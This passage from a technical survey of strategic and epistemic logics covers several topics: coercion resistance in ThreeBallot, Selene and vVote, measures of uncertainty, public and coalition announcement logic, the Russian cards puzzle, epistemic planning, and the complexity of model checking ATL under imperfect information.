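Tabatabaei and Jamroga apply ATLH to ThreeBallot, a paper voting system that Ronald Rivest proposed in 2006. In their simplified version for referendums, the voter's card has one row for each proposal and three columns. She votes for a proposal by filling two of the three spaces in its row, and against it by filling only one. She then separates the columns into three ballots, keeps a copy of one as a receipt, and puts all three originals in the box. Officials publish all the ballots, so she can check that one matches her receipt. Each voter fills at least one space per proposal, and those in favour fill a second, so the number of votes for a proposal is the number of filled spaces in its row minus the number of voters.

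A coercer learns nothing from the receipt alone, since the two missing ballots could complete it to any vote, but he can combine it with the published ballots. Here ●○ stands for a ballot with the space for A filled and the space for B empty, and so on. In an example with two voters, the first votes against both proposals with the ballots ○○, ●○ and ○●, and gives the coercer a copy of ○○. What he can infer depends on the second voter's ballots.

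| Second voter's ballots | Second voter's vote on A, B | Ways the first voter may have voted, given only the totals | Ways left, given the totals, the ballots and the receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ●○, ●○, ○● | yes, no | 2 | 1 |
| ○○, ●○, ●● | yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| ●○, ○●, ●● | yes, yes | 4 | 3 |
| ○○, ●●, ●● | yes, yes | 4 | 4 |

In the first row, the published ballots other than the receipt are three ●○ and two ○●. Two of these five belong to the first voter. If both were ●○, she would have filled no space for B, and if both were ○●, she would have filled none for A. The rules forbid either case, so she has one of each. The coercer therefore knows that she voted against both proposals.

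Experts disagreed about whether ThreeBallot is secure. As Tabatabaei and Jamroga describe the dispute, Rivest and Warren Smith argued that a coercer cannot get to know how somebody voted, while Andrew Appel argued that he can gain information about it. They suggest that both claims can be right, because one concerns knowledge and the other concerns partial information, and they offer a test for each:

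- **Knowledge:** for each way of voting, the voter and the coercer together cannot guarantee that she votes in that way and that he knows it, if the other voter votes differently. ThreeBallot passes, because the other voter's ballots may leave several possibilities open.
- **Information:** whatever the voter and the coercer do, he always has the full 2 bits of uncertainty, if the other voter votes differently. ThreeBallot fails, as the first three rows of the table show.

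These tests differ in more than their subject, however. The knowledge test asks what the pair can guarantee, and the information test asks what can ever happen. Applying each standard to both goals removes the contrast:

| | The coercer knows the whole vote | The coercer has less than 2 bits of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Can the voter and the coercer guarantee it? | no | no |
| Can it happen? | yes | yes |

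Tabatabaei and Jamroga's formula for the information test matches neither standard. It requires that the pair cannot guarantee that the coercer's uncertainty is maximal, which would be true even of a system that published every vote with the voter's name. Their example therefore shows that the verdict depends on whether a designer wants to rule out only attacks that are certain to succeed or also those that might succeed by luck. It does not show that ThreeBallot is safe against knowledge and unsafe against partial information.

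### Which possibilities remain

The third row of the ThreeBallot table is a better example of harmful partial information. The coercer knows neither how the voter voted on A nor how she voted on B, but he can rule out that she voted for both. If he ordered her to vote for both, he knows that she disobeyed, even though his uncertainty has fallen only from 2 bits to 1.58.

The number of bits does not depend on which possibility he has ruled out. If he had ruled out "yes on A and no on B" instead, his uncertainty would be the same, but she would be safe from this threat. For this purpose, the earlier condition for undetected disobedience, here ¬K_c ¬(V_A ∧ V_B), is more useful than a threshold below 2 bits. She is safe from every such threat only if his uncertainty is maximal.

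### What the totals give away

However, maximal uncertainty may be impossible whatever voting system is used. If only one of two voters supports A and neither supports B, the coercer can tell from the published totals that both voted against B. Even a perfect system then leaves the coercer with at most 1 bit of uncertainty about either voter. Tabatabaei and Jamroga exclude elections in which both voters vote the same way on everything, but they don't exclude this case. So no system that publishes the totals, ThreeBallot or not, can pass their information test.

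A fairer test would compare the coercer's uncertainty with the uncertainty he would have if he knew only the totals. With two voters, that is 1 bit for each proposal on which the voters disagreed. ATLH can express this test with a separate threshold for each possible result. ThreeBallot fails this test too, because in the first and third rows the ballots and the receipt reveal more than the totals do.

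When an election has many voters and only two proposals, the published ballots usually fit together in many ways, so the receipt reveals little. Long ballots make it easier for a coercer to identify the voter's other ballots. Suppose that a hundred voters vote on fifty proposals and fill in their spaces at random. For any one proposal, the chance that two unrelated ballots fit a given receipt is about 3/4, so the chance that they fit it for all fifty is less than one in a million. There are about 45,000 pairs to try, so if a coercer finds a pair that fits, it is very probably the voter's own.

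A threshold can also be too easy to meet. *STV+KH* (Kamiński, Kurpiewski and Jamroga, 2024) describes a model checker that supports ATLH and applies it to models of the voting protocol Selene with three candidates. The coercer can ensure that his uncertainty about a voter's choice is at most 2 bits once she has finished, but not that it is at most 1 bit. The paper concludes that he can reduce his uncertainty to 2 bits, but it is never higher than that, because a voter chooses one of the three candidates or none, which leaves four possibilities. Only the negative result is informative, and it means that he cannot be sure of narrowing her choice to two possibilities.

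*Towards Practical, On-the-Fly Verification of Strategic Ability for Knowledge and Information Flow* (Kurpiewski, Kamiński and Jamroga, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the coercer can keep his uncertainty about two facts at 2 bits or less. Two facts have only four combinations of truth values, so this is true in every model.

### Likely and unlikely possibilities

A coercer who is 99% sure how somebody voted still considers two possibilities, so his Hartley uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as if he had no idea. Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory, is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this gives about 0.08 bits. The two measures agree when all possibilities are equally likely. Tabatabaei and Jamroga chose Hartley's because a concurrent game structure contains no probabilities, which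 entropy requires.

The Hartley measure cannot express one of the examples that motivate ATLH, a worker who wants to be almost sure that the coffee machine makes good espresso. For a single fact, the measure is either 0 bits or 1 bit, so it cannot distinguish being almost sure from having no idea. It is more useful when there are many possibilities. When the safe leaks nineteen of the twenty binary digits of its code, the burglar's uncertainty falls from 20 bits to 1.

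Entropy can mislead as well. Suppose the owner of the safe uses her birthday as the code with probability ½, and otherwise picks at random from the million or so other codes. The entropy is about 11 bits, the same as for a random choice among two thousand codes, but a burglar who tries her birthday first succeeds half the time.

### How often an observer becomes certain

A different approach asks how probable it is that an observer will find something out. Mu, Motamed and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability*, extend a version of Strategy Logic in which both the outcomes of actions and the agents' choices can be random. The degree to which agent i can observe a property Φ, given everyone's strategies, is

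- the probability that the actual path has no look-alike on which Φ is false, given that Φ is true on the actual path.

A look-alike is any path in the model that produces the same observations for agent i, even if the agents' strategies could not produce it. The uninformed reading of knowledge also includes such paths.

In their example, one agent sends a message and another tries to copy it. The attempt has three possible outcomes:

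| Outcome | Probability | Does the sender see a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| copied, with a warning | 0.1 | yes |
| copied, without a warning | 0.1 | no |
| not copied | 0.8 | no |

The sender can be certain of the theft only after a warning, which comes in half of the cases when the message is copied, so the degree of observability is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. The same logic can also express the requirement that, whatever strategy agent 1 follows, the others have strategies that keep the degree to which agent 1 can observe Φ at or below 0.1, if Φ has a probability of at least 0.9.

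The degree measures how often the observer becomes certain, and it ignores weaker evidence. If no warning comes, the sender can lower their estimate of the probability of a theft from 0.2 to 1/9, but the degree does not change. If a warning could appear without a theft, even once in a million times, every theft would look the same to the sender as some case without a theft. The degree would then drop from 0.5 to 0, although a warning would still be almost conclusive.

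Model checking for this logic is undecidable if strategies can be arbitrary, even with one agent. It is decidable with memoryless strategies, but the algorithm of Mu and colleagues needs memory that grows triple exponentially with the size of the formula and double exponentially with the size of the model.

### Uncertainty goals with a probability

Kamiński, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2026), in *PSTV*, combine the uncertainty operator with probabilistic ability. In their logic, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥ᵖ γ means that A has a uniform memoryless strategy under which γ holds with probability at least p, whatever the other agents do. Their main example concerns vVote, a voting system that lets voters check on a public bulletin board how the system recorded their votes. The goal is that once a voter has voted for a certain candidate, she has at most 1 bit of uncertainty about this record.

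| Can the voter ensure this goal? | One voter | Two voters | Three voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| for certain | no | no | no |
| with probability at least 0.9 | yes | yes | no answer within three hours |

The model includes random errors in retrieving the record, which may be why no strategy guarantees success. Such a system can satisfy a probabilistic requirement even if it fails a strict one.

Kamiński and colleagues describe the operator as Shannon entropy, although Tabatabaei and Jamroga had defined it by counting. Entropy requires a probability for every state that an agent considers possible. In Kamiński and colleagues' small illustrative model, a voter no longer chooses how to vote. Chance determines her vote, with probability 0.3 for the first candidate and 0.7 for the second, which gives an entropy of about 0.88 bits for an observer who sees nothing else. If she does choose, the coercer's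 probabilities depend on his beliefs about her strategy, and the model has to specify those beliefs to define his entropy.

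## Goals reached by announcements and other informative actions

In the logics so far, the modeller fixes all the states and what each agent sees in them, and a strategy steers play through this fixed model. Dynamic epistemic logic instead treats telling somebody something as an operation that changes the model. The simplest such operation is a public announcement, for which Jan Plaza proposed a logic in 1989. Announcing ψ removes every state in which ψ is false. The result is a smaller model, M|ψ, with the same links as before between the remaining states. The truth clause is:

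- ⟨ψ⟩φ is true at state q of M if and only if ψ is true at q in M **and** φ is true at q in M|ψ.

In the three-state model of the carriage, each line below links two states that a robot cannot tell apart. The carriage is at position 0, and somebody announces that it is not at position 1.

```
before:   q1 ---robot 2--- q0 ---robot 1--- q2
after:                     q0 ---robot 1--- q2
```

Robot 2 now knows that the carriage is at position 0. Robot 1 learns nothing about the position, because it already knew that the carriage was not at position 1.

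Van Ditmarsch (2020) points out in *To Be Announced* that an announcement needs no speaker and can be something that everyone sees at the same moment, such as a light coming on. An announcement can also be about knowledge. "Robot 1 does not know the position" is false only in q1, so announcing it removes q1, as before. If both robots say at the same moment that they do not know the position, only q0 remains, and the position becomes common knowledge. If robot 1 speaks first, however, robot 2 works out the position and can no longer truthfully say the same.

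The new operator is convenient but adds no expressive power, because every formula with announcements is equivalent to one without them. For example, "after the announcement that the carriage is not at position 1, robot 2 knows that it is at position 0" is true exactly when the carriage is not at position 1 and robot 2 already knows that if the carriage is not at position 1, it is at position 0.

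### Truths that an announcement makes false

Suppose a coin under a cup shows heads, and somebody tells a guesser, "The coin shows heads and you do not know it." The announcement is true and removes the state in which the coin shows tails. The guesser now knows that the coin shows heads, so the sentence has become false. Logicians call a sentence of the form "p, and you do not know p" a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

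The guesser can never know the sentence "the coin shows heads and the guesser does not know that it does", because she would have to know that the coin shows heads and know that she does not know this. Other people can know it. Frederic Fitch used such sentences to argue that if there is a truth that nobody knows, then some truths can never be known.

Arbitrary public announcement logic has an operator ⟨!⟩, where ⟨!⟩φ means that φ is true after some true announcement. On one reading, a can come to know φ if ⟨!⟩K_a φ is true. This fails for the Moore sentence. But a can always find out whether φ is true, since ⟨!⟩(K_a φ ∨ K_a ¬φ) holds for every φ. Announcing the truth value of every basic fact that occurs in φ is enough, because the remaining states then agree on all these facts and therefore on φ. For the Moore sentence, a finds out that it is now false.

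An agent never loses knowledge of a plain fact by ruling out possibilities, so an announcement can never make the agent ignorant of that fact again.

### Who can say it, and who can spoil it

The operator ⟨!⟩ does not specify who makes the announcement. In group announcement logic, the members of a group G make their announcements simultaneously, and each can announce only what they know. Coalition announcement logic also lets the agents outside G make announcements at the same time.

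- **Group announcement, ⟨G⟩φ: there is** a statement for each member of G, which that member knows to be true, such that φ is true after they announce these statements together.
- **Coalition announcement, ⟨[G]⟩φ: there is** a statement for each member of G, which that member knows to be true, such that, **for all** statements that the other agents know and announce at the same time, φ is true afterwards.

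To avoid a circular definition, the statements may not themselves contain ⟨G⟩ or ⟨[G]⟩.

*Coalition and Group Announcement Logic* (Galimullin and Alechina, 2018) illustrates the difference with a train journey from Nottingham to Liverpool. Cath has just woken up and does not know whether the train has passed Manchester. Ann and Bob both know that it has not.

| Goal | Who tries to bring it about | Group announcement | Coalition announcement |
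|---|---|---|---|
| Cath finds out | Bob | yes | yes |
| Cath does not find out | Ann | yes | no |
| Cath does not find out | Ann and Bob | yes | yes |

Ann can leave Cath ignorant by saying something uninformative, such as "It either rains in Liverpool or it doesn't", unless Bob tells Cath. If the goal is instead that Cath finds out, nobody can spoil it, since further announcements do not take away knowledge of a plain fact.

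Coalition announcement logic obeys the laws of Pauly's Coalition Logic, with announcements as the only actions. The formula ⟨[G]⟩φ means that G can make an announcement after which φ is true, whatever the others announce at the same time. Galimullin and Alechina prove that if G can do this, it can also make an announcement after which φ is true whatever the others then reply. This is one direction of the equivalence one might expect. It holds because anything the others could learn from G's statement and then announce, they could have announced at the same moment in a conditional form, such as "If you say that, then I will know where we are."

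The converse is false, as van Ditmarsch reports. An announcement can remove differences on which a reply depends. Suppose that Bob knows p in one state but not in another. If he speaks at the same time as somebody announces p, he can still separate the two states by saying "I did not know that p". Afterwards he knows p in both, and there may be no statement left that is true in only one of them. The others therefore have more ways to interfere when they speak at the same time than when they speak afterwards.

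### The Russian cards puzzle

The puzzle now called the Russian cards puzzle comes from the 2000 Moscow Mathematical Olympiad. From seven cards numbered 0 to 6, Alice and Bob each draw three and Cath gets the last one. Each player sees only their own cards, and Cath hears everything Alice and Bob say. Alice and Bob want to tell each other their hands without Cath learning who holds any card except her own.

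Suppose Alice holds cards 0, 1 and 2, Bob holds 3, 4 and 5, and Cath holds 6. Alice can say that her hand is one of these five: 012, 034, 056, 135 or 246. Bob has a card from every hand on the list except 012, so he knows that this is hers. He would have learned her hand with any other three cards too, because any two hands on the list share at most one card. Together they use at least five of the seven cards, leaving at most two, so Bob must hold a card from at least one of them.

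Cath has card 6, which rules out only 056 and 246.

| Hands that Cath considers possible for Alice | Bob's hand in that case |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 0, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0, 2, 4 |

Alice holds each card from 0 to 5 in at least one row and Bob holds it in at least one other, so Cath cannot tell who has any of these cards. The same is true whichever card Cath has. Bob then says that Cath has card 6, which lets Alice work out his hand. Cath learns nothing from this, because Bob could have said it in all three cases.

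One simpler announcement that fails is "Either I have 012 or Bob does". It would be true if either of them had 012, but Alice has not seen Bob's cards, so she can know that it is true only if she has 012 herself. Cath can work this out and so learns Alice's cards. This is why the logic treats a statement ψ by Alice as the announcement of K_Alice ψ.

Alice could also say "My hand is 012 or 345". Bob would learn her hand, and Cath, who has card 6, would not learn any of Alice's cards. But if Cath had card 3, 4 or 5, she would know Alice's hand, and Alice cannot rule this out. The announcement keeps the secret, but Alice does not know that it will. The logic can express this difference with ordinary knowledge operators. ⟨Alice⟩φ means that some announcement by Alice achieves φ, while ⟨Alice⟩K_Alice φ means that she has an announcement after which she knows φ.

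Van Ditmarsch gives a general form for such security goals, ψ → ⟨{Alice, Bob}⟩(φ ∧ ψ), where φ is what the two want to learn and ψ is the condition they must preserve. A single group operator can represent a whole conversation because one joint announcement can carry the same information. For example, Alice reads out her list while Bob says, "If your hand is on that list, Cath has card 6." Bob would have to know Alice's list in advance to say this, but the formula does not require that.

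### Checking these statements

Model checking is PSPACE-complete for all three logics. On a finite model, an agent's announcement keeps some of the groups of states it cannot tell apart and removes the rest. There may be exponentially many possible announcements, but an algorithm can try them one at a time, reusing the same memory. Galimullin, Alechina and van Ditmarsch prove the result for coalition announcements in *Model Checking for Coalition Announcement Logic*. They also show that model checking is in P for a positive special case, where goals require only that agents know certain facts. The coalition then does best by announcing everything it knows, and the others do most harm by staying silent, so the algorithm needs to check only that combination.

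Satisfiability, the question of whether a formula is true in any model at all, is undecidable for all three logics. The proof reduces a known undecidable problem to it, whether a given set of square tiles can cover an infinite plane with matching edges. Van Ditmarsch, French and Galimullin (2021), in *No Finite Model Property for Logics of Quantified Announcements*, show further that some formulas are true only in infinite models. Their formula describes two sets of states, X and Y, with these properties:

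1. For each state x in X, some statement ψₓ is true at x and false throughout Y.
2. No announcement removes all of X and leaves some of Y.

If X were finite, one could announce that every ψₓ is false. This would remove all of X and keep all of Y, contrary to the second property, so X must be infinite. Van Ditmarsch reports that satisfiability becomes decidable if ⟨!⟩ ranges only over statements without knowledge operators.

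### Planning with actions that only some agents notice

Many informative actions are not public. Suppose a shop is open, but neither Alice nor Bob knows whether it is. A friend may whisper to Alice that it is open, and Bob cannot tell whether the friend did. An event model describes such an action with a set of possible events, a precondition for each event, and an indistinguishability relation between events for each agent. Here the events are "whisper", which requires that the shop is open, and "nothing", which has no precondition. Only Alice can tell them apart.

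Performing the action replaces each state with pairs, each made up of that state and an event whose precondition is true there. Two pairs look the same to an agent if their states look the same to it and so do their events.

| New state | Alice considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| open, whisper | only this state | all three states |
| open, nothing | open or closed, after nothing | all three states |
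| closed, nothing | open or closed, after nothing | all three states |

If the friend did whisper, Alice knows that the shop is open, and Bob does not know whether she knows. A public announcement is an event model with one event. Event models may also have postconditions, which describe how an event changes the facts.

An epistemic planning problem consists of a starting model, a finite list of actions and a goal that may concern knowledge. The plan existence problem is to decide whether some sequence of these actions reaches the goal. Announcements can only shrink a model, but the whisper turned two states into three, and longer plans can make a model grow without limit. An algorithm therefore cannot simply search all the models that may arise.

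Researchers had already proved that the plan existence problem is undecidable in general. Achilleos (2026) proves in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that it is also undecidable in the last open case, where actions change no facts and no precondition contains one knowledge operator inside another. In this case, an action may depend on whether Alice knows p, but not on whether Alice knows that Bob knows p.

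The proof starts from Post's Correspondence Problem. Given a finite set of blocks, each with a string of 0s and 1s on top and another below, the problem is to decide whether some row of these blocks, with repeats allowed, has the same string on top as below. No algorithm can decide this for every set of blocks. If block A has 1 on top and 10 below, and block B has 01 on top and 1 below, then the row A, B matches because both strings are 101.

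Achilleos turns any set of blocks into a planning problem. The model contains two chains of linked states, one for the upper string and one for the lower. With two agents, the links alternate between them, so each step along a chain goes one level deeper into what one agent thinks the other considers possible. Each block has an action that extends both chains. Another action permanently ends this stage, after which the planner can only remove a final 0 or a final 1 from both chains at once. Trying to remove a symbol that is not at the end of both chains leaves a permanent mark of failure.

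| Action | Upper chain | Lower chain |
|---|---|---|
| add block A | 1 | 10 |
| add block B | 101 | 101 |
| end the first stage | 101 | 101 |
| remove 1 | 10 | 10 |
| remove 0 | 1 | 1 |
| remove 1 | empty | empty |

The goal holds when the planner has added at least one block, both chains are empty and there is no mark of failure. A plan exists exactly when the blocks have a matching row. An algorithm that decides whether a plan exists would therefore solve Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can do.

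Several restrictions make plan existence decidable again:

- **Preconditions and postconditions mention only plain facts.**
- **The actions are separable**, which means that no two preconditions in an action can be true together. Each state then combines with at most one event, so the model cannot grow.
- **The plan has a maximum length.**
- **There is only one agent**, and it knows what it does not know. If actions change no facts, they then only remove possibilities, so a plan needs no more steps than the starting model has states. The problem is NP-complete.

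The difficulty comes from having a fixed list of actions. Van Ditmarsch reports a result by Hales for a logic that can express that some event model, not limited to such a list, achieves a goal. In models with no conditions on the links between states, it is decidable whether such an event model exists, and an algorithm can construct one if it does.

Few planners for this setting accept unrestricted problems, and those that do are slow. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, train a neural network to estimate how far a model is from the goal, so that the planner can try the most promising models first.

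### From plans to games

*Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) drops the planning assumption that nothing else happens while a plan is carried out. First, a controller who sees everything takes turns with an environment that may choose its actions to prevent the goal, while the agents only watch and update their knowledge. Then the agents themselves play, with some cooperating against the rest, and each must follow a uniform strategy.

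The results depend on the type of action. Public actions are seen by everyone and, unlike public announcements, may change facts. Propositional actions have preconditions and postconditions about plain facts only, but some agents may not notice the actions. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time exponential in the input length, and it contains PSPACE.

| Does this exist? | Public announcements | Public actions | Propositional actions | All actions |
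|---|---|---|---|---|
| a plan | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| a winning strategy for the controller | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| a winning joint strategy for cooperating agents | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |

Adding an opponent makes public actions harder to reason about but never makes a decidable problem undecidable here. With propositional actions, the problem is undecidable only when cooperating agents must act on different information, and two such agents are enough. It becomes decidable if the cooperating agents can be ordered so that each knows at least as much as the next. With public announcements or public actions, replacing the controller with agents who see less does not raise the complexity class.

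### Granting and removing actions

Announcements change what agents know but not what they can do. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, add updates of both kinds to strategic logic. Their logic ATEL-D extends ATL with knowledge, uniform memoryless strategies and two operators:

- [φ : α → A, B]⁺ψ means that ψ is true after an update that gives the agents in A the action α in every state where φ is true, and tells everyone in A and B whether φ is true.
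- [φ : α → A, B]⁻ψ is the same, except that the update removes α. If this would leave an agent with no action in some state, the agent keeps all its actions there.

The update informs an agent by cutting its links between states where φ is true and states where it is false. The agents in A must learn whether φ is true, because an agent must have the same actions in states it cannot tell apart. If no agent receives an action and everyone is in B, the update is a public announcement of whether φ is true. Plaza's version removes states instead of cutting links.

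In the main example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circular route through a salon, a patient's room and a balcony. The tank moves only if both go the same way. The patient's room is one step to the right of the salon, or two steps to the left through the balcony. Robot 1 can go either way, but robot 2 can only go left. Robot 1 cannot tell the salon from the balcony, and robot 2 cannot tell the salon from the patient's room. They are in the salon and want to reach the patient in one step.

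| Where robot 2 gains the action "right" | Who learns whether the tank is in such a place | Can the robots now do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| everywhere | both | no | The condition is true everywhere, so neither learns where it is. |
| outside the patient's room | robot 2 | no | Robot 1 still thinks they may be on the balcony, where it should go left. |
| only in the salon | both | yes | Both know that they are in the salon. |

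Each robot knows even before the third update that the update would let them succeed, so either could ask for it. These answers assume subjective ability, but the truth clause that Galimullin and colleagues give defines objective ability. Under that clause, the first update would already be enough, because "both go right" succeeds from the salon.

Removing actions can help prevent an outcome. For example, the balcony is warm, and heat may damage the tank. If robot 2 is given the action "right" everywhere and robot 1 loses the action "left" outside the patient's room, the tank cannot reach the balcony before it has been in the patient's room, whatever the robots do.

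Model checking ATEL-D is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, the same as for ATL_ir, and without the knowledge operators it is P-complete, like ATL. The updates do not raise the complexity because the formula specifies exactly which ones to make. Deciding whether some series of updates up to a given length makes a goal true is harder. This problem is NP-complete without knowledge, and Galimullin and colleagues leave its complexity open for updates that also change what agents know.

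## How hard the model-checking problems are

When strategies must be uniform, the fixpoint method that checks ATL quickly can report an ability that does not exist, as in the example of Bob's safe. This happens because the actions it picks for different states may not fit into one uniform strategy.

The fixpoint method can also miss an ability that exists. Suppose a man without memory stands in a corridor with two doors leading to rooms that look the same. In the left room, a green button opens a safe and a red one sets off an alarm. In the right room, the buttons are swapped. From the corridor, he is sure to open the safe with the uniform strategy "take the left door, then press green". Once inside, he no longer knows which room he is in, so neither button is sure to work. Under subjective ability, the fixpoint method works backwards from the open safe and never adds the left room to its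 set, so it never adds the corridor either.

Jamroga and colleagues prove that the direct fixpoint translation of an ATL_ir formula can be true when the formula is false, and false when it is true. In the experiments of *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015), checking the translation was much faster than checking ATL_ir, but its answers did not correlate with the correct ones. The translation instead expresses the ability to work out a new strategy in each state along the way.

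### Guessing a whole strategy

An algorithm for ATL_ir has to consider whole strategies. A uniform memoryless strategy is a finite table with one action for each group of states that look the same to the agent. Fifty groups with two actions each give about 10¹⁵ possible tables, but checking one table is easy. The algorithm deletes every transition that contradicts the table and then tests whether the goal holds on all the remaining paths, as in older temporal logics. Deciding whether coalition A has a uniform strategy for γ from state q is therefore in NP, with the table as evidence for a "yes" answer.

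The full algorithm works through the formula from the inside out:

1. For K_a φ, it collects the states whose look-alikes for agent a all satisfy φ. This takes polynomial time and no guessing, and so does the uncertainty operator of ATLH.
2. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ, it puts one question to an NP oracle for each state: is there a table for A under which γ holds on every path? The paths start at that state for objective ability, and at every state that some member considers possible for subjective ability.
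3. It replaces the part it has just checked with a new basic fact, true in the states it found, and moves outwards.

The number of oracle questions is at most the number of states times the number of strategic operators, so the problem is in Δ₂ᵖ.

One example is the two-candidate referendum in which the voter can show the coercer proof of her vote and he can punish her. The formula ⟨⟨c⟩⟩F (¬K_c vote₁ → pun) says that the coercer can make sure he either knows she voted for candidate 1 or punishes her. The condition in parentheses is evaluated at the end of the game. The algorithm first finds the states where K_c vote₁ is true and then looks for a strategy table.

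| What the voter does | Does he know that she voted for 1? | His action in a winning table |
|---|---|---|
| votes for 1, shows proof | yes | let her go |
| votes for 1, refuses | no | punish |
| votes for 2, refuses | no | punish |
| votes for 2, shows proof | no | punish |

The two rows with a refusal look the same to him and require the same action. He chooses between two actions in each of three situations, so there are eight possible tables, and this one works.

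A single table can confirm a "yes" answer, but confirming "no" means ruling out every table, and nobody knows a short proof of this in general. Because formulas can negate and nest strategic operators, the algorithm needs both "yes" and "no" answers from the oracle. This is why the problem is in Δ₂ᵖ but is not known to be in NP.

### Why the problem is that hard

Schobbens proved that the problem is NP-hard and belongs to Δ₂ᵖ. The idea of the NP part is to turn Boolean satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, into a game. Take a formula such as

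(x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y).

An opponent picks one of the three clauses. The player picks a part of it, such as "not x", and then declares whether x is true or false. She wins if her declaration makes the part she picked true. The states in which she declares a value for x all look the same to her, whichever clause and part led there. A uniform memoryless strategy therefore gives each variable one value. With these values, she can win against any choice of clause exactly when they satisfy the formula. Here she wins by declaring both variables true. If she could tell the states apart, she could always win by declaring the value that makes the part she picked true.

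Wojciech Jamroga and Jürgen Dix closed the remaining gap in 2008 by proving that the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. They start from a list of satisfiability questions in which each may depend on the answers to earlier ones. At stage i, the player claims answers to the earlier questions, and the opponent either tests the current formula or challenges an earlier claim, say the one about question j. If she claimed "yes", play moves to stage j, where she must win. If she claimed "no", play passes through a state marked "neg", and the formula requires that she has no winning strategy from stage j. He and colleagues, who adapt the technique, use the formula

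```
φ_(k+1)  =  <<A>> (not neg) U ( yes  or  (neg and <<∅>>X not φ_k) )
```

Each level contains the previous one only once, so the formula stays short.

Checking ATL_ir by trying every table takes exponential time, but nobody has proved that every method does. Completeness for Δ₂ᵖ does not prove it, because if P equals NP, then Δ₂ᵖ also equals P and a polynomial algorithm exists.

### Longer goals and longer memories

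*The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) collects the results for the main logics on explicit models.

| Logic | Uniform memoryless strategies | Perfect recall, perfect information | Perfect recall, imperfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | P-complete | undecidable |
| ATL* | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
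| Strategy Logic | PSPACE-complete | non-elementary | undecidable |

The problems in the first column are in PSPACE because each strategy can be stored as a table with at most one entry per state. A program can try the strategies one at a time, reusing the same memory, even when a Strategy Logic formula alternates between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". Adding knowledge operators does not change this, so SLK with uniform memoryless strategies is PSPACE-complete too.

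In the second column, memory makes model checking much harder for ATL* and Strategy Logic. A problem is in 2EXPTIME if an algorithm solves it in doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. "Non-elementary" means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed. 2EXPTIME-complete and non-elementary problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems are solvable in exponential time but not in polynomial time, and a 2EXPTIME-complete problem is at least as hard as all of these.

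### Two allies who see different things

When agents have perfect recall and imperfect information, no algorithm can check even the simple formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok, which means that agents 1 and 2 can avoid errors forever. Alur and colleagues had announced that model checking ATL is undecidable in this setting, based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea gave a full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

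Dima and Ţiplea start from Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that stands at one cell and is in one of finitely many internal states. At each step, the machine writes a symbol, changes its internal state and moves the head one cell left or right. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will run forever. Dima and Ţiplea turn each machine into a game in which two allies can avoid errors forever exactly when the machine never halts.

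An opponent walks along the tape from the left and stops at a cell or at the separator between two cells. The rest of the play follows what happens there. The allies do not see where he stopped. Ally 1 notices each time he reaches a new cell, and ally 2 notices each time he reaches a new separator.

| Where the opponent stops | Signals ally 1 has noticed | Signals ally 2 has noticed |
|---|---|---|
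| left border | 0 | 0 |
| cell 1 | 1 | 0 |
| separator 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cell 2 | 2 | 1 |
| separator 2 | 2 | 2 |
| cell 3 | 3 | 2 |

Ally 1 cannot tell a cell from the separator to its right, and ally 2 cannot tell a separator from the cell to its right. These indistinguishable pairs link all the places into one chain.

Suppose the head is at cell 2 in internal state q, and the machine's rules make it move right and change to q′. The game represents this step in two moves:

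1. In the play at cell 2, ally 1 must choose the action "q to q′, right", since anything else is an error. The play at separator 2 looks the same to ally 1, who must therefore choose the same action there.
2. At separator 2, the action leads to a state in which ally 2 must now choose "q to q′, right" to avoid an error. The play at cell 3 looks the same to ally 2, who must therefore choose this action there as well. Its effect at cell 3 is that the head arrives in state q′.

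For a move to the left, the allies swap roles. Elsewhere both do nothing. The allies never communicate, so each has to simulate the machine and count signals to work out when to act. If the machine halts, no correct action exists at the head's cell, and an error follows. If it runs forever, the allies can go on forever.

If the allies cannot succeed, some fixed number of steps is enough for every joint strategy to fail, so a program can discover this by examining ever longer finite parts of the game. But no program can confirm every case in which they can succeed.

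The proof needs both memory and different observations. Allies without memory could not count signals, and they would have only finitely many strategies. Dima and Ţiplea note that the allies' strategies are easy to compute, so they attribute the undecidability to the way the two indistinguishability relations interlock. Achilleos used a similar chain, with links that alternate between two agents, to prove that epistemic planning is undecidable.

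### Breaking the chain

Four restrictions make model checking with perfect recall decidable again, and each removes something that the construction needs.

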